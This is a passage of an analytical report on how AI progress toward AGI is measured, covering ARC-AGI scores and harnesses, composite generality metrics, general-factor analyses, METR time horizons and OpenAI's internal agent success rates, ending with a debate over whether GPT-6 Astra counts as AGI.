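|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best open competition entry | 53.5% | not given |
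| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 88% | $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $12 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $14 |
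| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $475 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $342 |

(The competition entries ran under tight limits on computing power and faced a separate set of private tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the commercial models.)

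Scores have risen faster on each new version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. On ARC-AGI-1, they took about five years to pass 50 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, they went from under 5 percent to 84.6 percent in less than a year, and on ARC-AGI-3, from 0.5 percent to 62.7 percent in about half a year.

The two rows for Gemini 3 Pro show why the cost column matters. The company Poetiq put the model in a loop that proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and revises it. Without changing the model, this raised the score by 23 points at 38 times the cost.

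Falling costs can also be misleading. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of OpenAI's 390-fold saving on ARC-AGI-1 to running fewer attempts in parallel on each task. The test did become that much cheaper to run, but the model itself didn't necessarily become 390 times as efficient.

People are still far cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, while Astra's cheaper run in the table cost $342 a game.

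### Why GPT-6 Astra got two scores

Astra's two scores came out on the same day and cover the same private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they differ because of what each harness keeps between moves. The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes the model puts in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for the purpose to keep the reasoning from one move to the next and compress the record when it gets too long.

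| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Memory mattered more here than extra reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with reasoning switched off than at the low setting, possibly because a model with no private reasoning writes more of its working into the visible notes, which this harness keeps.

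OpenAI had argued for the more generous conditions before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the record raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text the model produced to a sixth. OpenAI wrote that without these settings, the model has to figure out the game again at every move and can no longer see its early moves once the record passes 175,000 characters. OpenAI also uses both settings in its own products, so the higher score is closer to what a customer would get. The company benefits from a higher score, but its argument is good.

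ARC Prize favors the 62.7 percent score because the Standard harness treats every company's model the same way. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Another possible argument for this score is that outsiders can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so they can't tell what information the model carries from move to move.

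At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize refused to count results from special harnesses. The Decoder reported Chollet's argument that a truly general system shouldn't need human guidance for a task that ordinary people manage without any. The foundation had seen a harness built at Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and leave it at 0 on another. The objection is strong against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but it doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games and only preserves what the model has worked out. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

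The Standard scores are better for measuring progress over time because they form a series, while 99.9 percent is a fairer measure of what the product can do. Many outlets, including TNW by its own admission, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness.

Astra scored far higher than Sol in both setups. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol scored 7.8 percent. With memory switched on, Astra scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort on the private games, while Sol scored 38.3 percent on the easier public ones. So better memory alone does not produce a nearly perfect score.

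Harness results that ARC Prize has not verified deserve more scepticism. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness called Tycho with a score of 100 percent on the public games, at a cost of $2,986, five weeks before Astra's launch. A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence of ability, since developers can study them for as long as they like. ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100 percent on them by replaying human moves.

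### Unfamiliar tasks or a familiar format

The rise in scores on the ARC tests could mean that models have become good at unfamiliar tasks, or that developers trained them on this kind of task until it was familiar.

There is some direct evidence that models were familiar with the first two versions of ARC. The puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had seen a lot of ARC data and that this probably helped. They could not say how much it helped, or whether Google had trained on the data deliberately. Knowing the colour code also does not imply knowing the answers to private tasks.

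However, a developer doesn't need those answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After a few million rounds, little in the private tasks would be new to the model. The winners of the 2025 competition openly used this kind of method, and needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

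A system can score respectably on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without general capability, even if general capability would help. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 percent with 7 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model, and it can't hold a conversation or write a program.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0, 68.8 and 0.5 percent on the three tests, all within a couple of months. One would expect a smaller drop on the third if the model's skill at the first two were a general skill at unfamiliar tasks. But the drop exaggerates how little of that skill carried over, because the third test's games also require exploration and a long memory, the scoring penalizes wasted moves severely, and the harness discarded the model's private reasoning.

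Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of ability than scores on the first two versions, because its designers had learned from them. They published only 25 games and kept 110 private, with mostly different mechanics. They also tested whether a single short program could solve two games, which would have meant the games were too alike. Practising on the public games should therefore help less than practising on the old puzzles did.

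Astra's play on the private games also looked like learning. ARC Prize reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter, took fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Trying moves at random would have taken far more. In its notes, Astra created a shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan sequences of moves.

Exposure to the test tasks alone can't explain the earlier gains either. The public ARC-AGI-1 tasks have been on the web since 2019, but language models without reasoning still did badly on that test in March 2026. Scores rose sharply only when models could work through a problem before answering.

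The move count doesn't include practice before the game begins. A company could train a model on a million invented games, and the model would then play a new one with very few wasted moves. By Chollet's definition, that practice should count against the model. People have also played games before, but far fewer than a million. Outsiders don't know how much of this practice Astra had, so they can't calculate how efficiently it acquired the skill.

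Astra probably didn't achieve its result by memorising answers. More plausibly, it can learn small games with fixed rules, and its developers may have trained it to do so on purpose. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but does not claim that it is AGI, and notes that real situations are messier and more open-ended than these games.

A fourth version of the test would only partly show whether scores reflect ability or preparation. Scores collapsed at the launch of both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but another collapse would not prove that models had only learned the old format. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so low scores at launch are partly a result of the design. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with such tasks any more. By that criterion, the difficulty of writing the next test is a better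 measure than the first scores on it.

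## Measuring how general a system is

Chollet's criterion for AGI is that no tasks remain that are easy for people but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't produce a score, because nobody can try every task. To put a number on generality, researchers have to choose a limited set of tasks and decide how much each counts. Two careful researchers can choose differently and rank the same systems in opposite orders.

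### Choosing and weighting the tasks

Physical skill is a good example. Early ideas of AGI included making coffee and fixing a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, but most of the field adopted narrower definitions when robotics fell behind other computing. Recent proposals still disagree. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, leave physical skill out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives it half the weight:

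generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

The table applies both rules to two imaginary systems.

| System | Cognitive average | Sensorimotor score | Physical skill left out | Physical skill counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 90 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Household robot | 50 | 60 | 50 | 55 |

The chatbot leads by 40 points under the first rule and trails by 10 under the second. It falls behind once physical skill counts for more than 40 percent of the score. A law firm and a care home would have good reasons to choose different weights.

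If one system is at least as good as another at everything, changing the weights can't reverse their ranking. It is therefore usually safer to call a new model more general than its predecessor than to call it more general than a rival with different strengths.

*How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" with no fixed set of tasks. A judge designs the tasks and keeps them secret from both the AI and the human who takes the test for comparison, so developers can't prepare for particular questions. But judges would choose different tasks, and a system might pass with one judge and fail with another. Results from different judges in different years would also be a poor record of progress.

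### Ten abilities and a total

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They choose which abilities to count using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The researchers adapted ten broad abilities to AI and made each worth 10 points.

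| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
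| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot the odd one out in a set of pictures | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. Twelve of those points came from sight and sound, with ten in the visual and auditory rows and two in the parts of working memory that involve images. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no credit for either sense. Speech recognition is worth four points, and GPT-5 earned all of them. A developer can therefore raise the total suddenly by connecting a new kind of input, even if the model's reasoning improves only gradually. Mathematics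 and reasoning contributed 13 points, while long-term memory and speed contributed none.

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every row, so no choice of weights could put the older model ahead. The weights do affect each model's score, though. Schools teach three of the ten abilities (knowledge, literacy and mathematics), and the web is full of material on them. Without those three, GPT-4 scores 13 percent and GPT-5 40 percent.

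A system's score also depends on how the parts of each ability are weighted. Hearing has five parts, and speech recognition counts four times as much as rhythm. GPT-5 earns 60 percent of the marks for hearing under these weights, but Fourati (2025) calculates in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that it would earn 33 percent if all five parts counted equally.

GPT-5's score of 57 percent also doesn't mean that it has 57 percent of an ordinary person's ability, because full marks require mastery of everything on the list, which many well-educated adults would not achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report a matching score from a sample of people. Instead of setting an official exam, they describe tasks that anyone can use to mark a system by hand, and they accept that different markers may arrive at different totals. The lack of a fixed exam makes the definition harder to train for than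 a fixed benchmark, but it also means that a difference of a few points between two models could come from the marker.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes standards for judging claims about AGI, gives the definition partial credit for stability. Psychologists drew up the underlying theory, so the definition's proponents can't easily change the list of abilities to favour a particular model. But they can still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and how much outside memory a system may use. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

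### Comparing a system with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), compares a system with humans on each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing how far to trust one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

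The two lists overlap, but the same improvement would count for more on one than on the other. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, whereas Burnell and colleagues want to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Mathematical knowledge is a separate category worth ten points on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, but a small part of memory on Burnell and colleagues' list.

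Burnell and colleagues propose three stages of testing. A system first does a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent body checks the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. One above the median on all ten can match "at least 50% of the human sample".

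That second standard is stricter than it sounds, because few people are above average at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, a little higher than psychologists usually find, about one in 11 would be (assuming normally distributed scores). A system that only just met the standard would then be better rounded than roughly nine-tenths of the people in the sample. Most people fail the standard, yet nobody doubts that their intelligence is general, so the size of a weakness matters more than whether it falls below the median.

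Percentiles can also make steady improvement look sudden where people's scores are close together. Most adults can repeat back between five and nine digits. A system that improved from four digits to ten would go from near the bottom of the human range to near the top, and further improvement would hardly change its percentile.

Tools also make generality harder to measure. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the system's components and customers use them together. They admit that the same model then counts as more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

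So far this is only a plan. The paper gives example profiles of hypothetical systems and reports large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

### How much strengths can make up for weaknesses

A plain average lets an excellent score in one area cancel out a terrible score in another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages called generalised means:

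M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, and as p becomes extremely negative, it approaches the lowest score. The table compares three profiles of ten abilities.

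| Profile | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scores of 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Six of 85 and four of 15 | 57 | 42 | 30 |
| Six of 95 and four of 0 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

The last profile has a geometric mean of 0 because multiplying anything by zero gives zero. One score of 0 would have been enough.

The right rule for combining the scores depends on how many abilities each task needs. If each task needed only one, a system with the last profile could do six kinds of task very well, and the plain average would describe it fairly. If every task needed all ten, the system could do none of them, and the geometric mean would be right. Most tasks need several abilities but not all ten, so the right rule is somewhere between the two.

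Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24. (His plain average for GPT-5 is 58, a point higher than the published total.) The aim is sensible, but a large part of the score depends on an arbitrary constant. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its result zero for every p of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. Without this change, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of the 16 he reports. If he had used 1 percent, which no practical test could distinguish from a millionth, the geometric mean would be 39 and the overall score would rise from 24 to about 36.

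Fourati also argues that his scores match results on difficult benchmarks better than the plain average does. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, closer to his score of 24 than to the average of 58. But percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 later passed 80 percent, which doesn't mean that AI had become 80 percent general.

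The choice of average also affects whether progress looks incremental. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise identical. On Hendrycks and colleagues' figures, its plain average would rise from 57 to 60 and its true geometric mean from 0 to 54. A strict rule will tend to show no progress for years and then a jump when developers fix the last serious weakness. The jump could be real for users if that weakness had kept them from handing over whole projects.

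Developers can sometimes work around a weakness without removing it, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a programmer may give a model an entire codebase at the start of every session because the model remembers nothing from the last one. A workaround can be very effective for the length of a game. On ARC-AGI-3, software that preserved Astra's reasoning between moves raised a middling score to a nearly perfect one. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds are too expensive and unreliable for tasks that take days or weeks of accumulated experience, so they would not count them as long-term memory, although someone who cares only about what a system can do today might.

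### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists also study general intelligence by looking at how abilities vary together. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to do well on spatial puzzles and memory tests. A single "general factor" accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in such scores, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

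Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They put the scores on a common scale, calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, and look for the one weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, that combination accounts for this share:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

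With five unrelated tests the share is 20 percent, and with five tests that correlate at 0.875 it is 90 percent.

Studies find a stronger factor in language models than in people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports a share of 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites 66 percent from Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The methods differ, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but in all three studies a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. This correlation is also why a single-number index such as the ECI works as well as it does.

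Ilić and Gignac suggest using the term AGI for the factor itself rather than for a human level of ability. Every language model would then have some AGI, and better models would have more. This usage is consistent, but it gives no way to determine whether a particular system has matched people.

The method also can't detect an ability that every model lacks, because it analyses differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. If every other model did too, scores on that test would not vary, and adding them to the analysis would change nothing. The analysis can therefore find a dominant general factor even when the models have serious gaps.

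### Whether the factor is only scale

The models in these studies differ enormously in size and training compute, which could produce a general factor without any shared skill. Suppose ten tests measure ten unrelated skills, but three-quarters of the variation in every score comes from the model's scale. Each pair of tests will then correlate at 0.75, and in a factor analysis one factor will account for 75 percent of the variation, the same figure as in the study of 156 models. Krakauer adds two more possible causes: models learn from much the same text, and later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything because companies design them to.

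In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) examined the role of model size in scores from a public leaderboard of open models. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which appeared to be a proxy for model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that accounted for size separately. The dominant factor disappeared, the remaining narrower capabilities were easier to interpret, and the new model predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the usual scaling methods did. This is good evidence that size explains much of the factor among open models. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis on those models.

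*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also questions some designers' claim that a new benchmark measures general intelligence because its results correlate with those of older benchmarks. If the older benchmarks actually measured training compute, the correlation would suggest that the new one does too.

The objection undermines the claim that one human-like reasoning ability lies behind all of a model's scores, but not the claim that the model has improved broadly. If a larger model really is better at law, chemistry and translation, it is more capable across those fields, whatever caused the improvement. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether to infer a single ability from people's test scores. Charles Spearman, who described the general factor in 1904, thought it reflected a kind of mental energy, while Godfrey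 Thomson replied that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. Correlations alone can't settle this. With AI, researchers could at least train one copy of a model on a single skill and check whether unrelated skills improve, an experiment that is impossible with people.

Krakauer also found that the factor seemed to weaken over time. On four tests, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised, but warns that the samples are too small to confirm it. They are certainly too small, because the leading component would have accounted for about 60 percent on average even if the four later models had scored at random. By then, the best models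 were also close to full marks on some of the older tests, which lowers correlations because the remaining differences are mostly noise.

### Time horizons in different domains

The general factor shows whether abilities rise together, but not whether they are at the same level. METR's time horizons are better for comparing levels because they use the same unit, human working time, in every domain. Most of METR's headline tasks involve software and research. In 2025 METR applied the method to other kinds of work. It found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. On these figures, a model that could handle two-hour programming tasks would have managed visual computer tasks of only one to three minutes.

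This is a clear case of jaggedness, where one system's ability differs greatly between tasks that people find about equally hard. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, so if horizons for computer use also doubled every four months, they would be about two years behind those for software. The two abilities could still be almost perfectly correlated across models, because correlation does not measure such gaps.

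The choice of tasks can therefore change a headline horizon far more than a new model does. For example, a model might have a 50 percent horizon of two hours on software tasks and two minutes on visual computer use. If success falls with task length at the same rate in both (β = 1 in METR's curve), the model's horizon on a test with equal numbers of each would be about 15 minutes, or about an eighth of its horizon on software alone.

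The method works only if success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, which may not be true in some domains. OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, although more expensive jobs probably take longer.

The gap in computer use has probably changed since 2025. AGI Society lists an OpenAI-reported score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But converting that score into a time horizon requires data on how long people take to do the same tasks, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the gap remains.

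### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Three days after OpenAI launched Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Brockman had already said that he personally thought so. AGI Society, which runs the conference series on the subject, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. It pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

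Astra meets only the loosest definitions of general AI, which earlier models also met. It does not meet the most demanding ones, and it has not been tested against those that cover a wide range of mental abilities. The table combines AGI Society's comparison with the other evidence.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Astra's status |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 view | Doing things that nobody directly trained the system to do | Met, as earlier models had |
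| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Turing's Imitation Game | Conversation like a person's | Untested; evidence comes from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something that its designers can't account for | Untested; evidence comes from earlier GPT models |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | Untested; GPT-5 scored 57% |
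| Burnell and colleagues | At or above the human median on ten faculties | Untested; some of the tests don't exist yet |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not met; it requires a robot |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Completing at least eight | Not met at launch |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Depends on evidence from real jobs |

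The best evidence for Astra is its performance on ARC-AGI-3, but that test covers only part of what people mean by general intelligence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. A high score corresponds most closely to on-the-spot reasoning, one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.

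AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. A company's models may together have a wider range of abilities than any single one, so claims about Astra need evidence of what Astra itself can do.

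Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose their ten tasks for a bet at the end of 2024. AGI Society notes that the two regarded success on eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten. This was his impression, not the result of a formal test.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses critics of changing their criteria for AGI. It complains that Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in the bet, several of which it says are closer to tests of superintelligence. The accusation of shifting is weak, since the bet came almost a year before the definition. The complaint about difficulty is fairer, because failing a test that most people would also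 fail can't show that a system is less general than a person.

The two definitions based on human abilities avoid that problem better than the bet does, but there is no result for Astra under either. In August 2026, shortly before the launch, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Gains in reasoning and vision could have raised Astra's total score a lot even if it still scored zero for memory storage. The first thing to check is memory storage, which is easy to test. A tester could give Astra an address on Monday and ask for it on Friday in a new session, without supplying the earlier conversation.

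## Comparing test results with real work

No test can settle whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, because that definition is about economically valuable work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, says that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". OpenAI and Google have since published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI agents, and the rates are far lower than benchmark results would suggest. In mathematics, however, models have helped to prove results that professionals had failed to prove for more than a century.

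### How test tasks differ from jobs

METR's researchers listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin bases much of his criticism in *Against the METR graph* on them. A program scores every task, so few tasks need people to judge what a good answer would be. The agent has no colleagues or competitors in the test environment. Few tasks require care with a limited resource or penalize mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty program in a test can usually run it, see the error and try again, but an employee who sends a customer the wrong contract can't take it back.

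METR's researchers also rated how messy their longer tasks were. Witkin points out that no model then available had a success rate above 30 percent on the messier half, and he thinks this should have been the main result. Those models are now old, so the number is only of historical interest. Like Marcus's, his argument is a stronger objection to treating a time horizon as the length of job a model can take over than to using time horizons to measure the pace of progress.

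Real work also depends on things nobody writes down for the worker, such as what a client said last month. The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to build some of this into GDPx, a test it released in November 2026. GDPval, an older OpenAI test of professional tasks, gives the model every detail it needs in the prompt. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, GDPx instead puts models in simulated workplaces in 11 fields, normally with a limit of eight hours per task. In the finance example, the model joins a private equity deal and has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12 percent of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

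A score of 12 percent in the first month is a poor guide to later scores, as the ARC tests showed. Safety filters also lowered some models' results in fields such as biology. But the low scores suggest that much of the difficulty is in working out what the task involves, which most benchmarks spell out for the model.

Tests can also understate how useful a model is. A person working with an agent can answer its questions and stop it when it goes wrong, and even a half-finished job may save them an afternoon of work. Most benchmark scores reflect none of this.

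### METR's longer and messier tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The other main conclusion, also in the full title, is that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks to the set because the existing ones no longer separated the best models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR estimated how long the added tasks would take people, so the one-week figure is less certain than the two-hour horizons of 2025.

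The update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

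The first result is less damaging if the same researchers would have called few human proposals useful, and most first ideas for an experiment are poor. Still, a model that can do a week of programming could not propose a single test that professional test designers wanted to use. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

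### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish figures on how its researchers use coding agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that, in the same data, people had to step in more than half the time on tasks of four to eight hours. Both can be true because the definition requires the system to be able to do such tasks but doesn't set a success rate, which an employer would care about.

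OpenAI extended the data in a second *Research acceleration* post in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

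| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, all tasks | 69% |
| Analysis, all tasks | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure, all tasks | 43% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Unlike benchmark scores, these figures come from work that researchers wanted done, but they are less exact. The job lengths are estimates because nobody repeated each job by hand to time it, and the success rates are estimates too. TechRadar adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

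Researchers evidently find the agents valuable despite the failures. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's people or 30 percent of its computing power. Because the question was hypothetical, staff may have overstated what they would give up, but they could just as easily have given an answer near zero.

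It is much less clear that all this use has made OpenAI's models improve faster. According to the Russian report, agents work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, 11 times the earlier level. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024, though the two figures come from different versions of the index. Some of the benefit may not have arrived yet, since research done in October can take months to reach a finished model. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity.

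Staff also said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came mostly from people. Those who work on safety and post-training credited people with all of them. Pretraining researchers had developed some solutions with OpenAI's Codex agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

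### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks give a badly misleading picture of AI's ability to do research. He finds that the longest tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes long at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart, covering a single period, that the company published when it released its Gemini Argon model.

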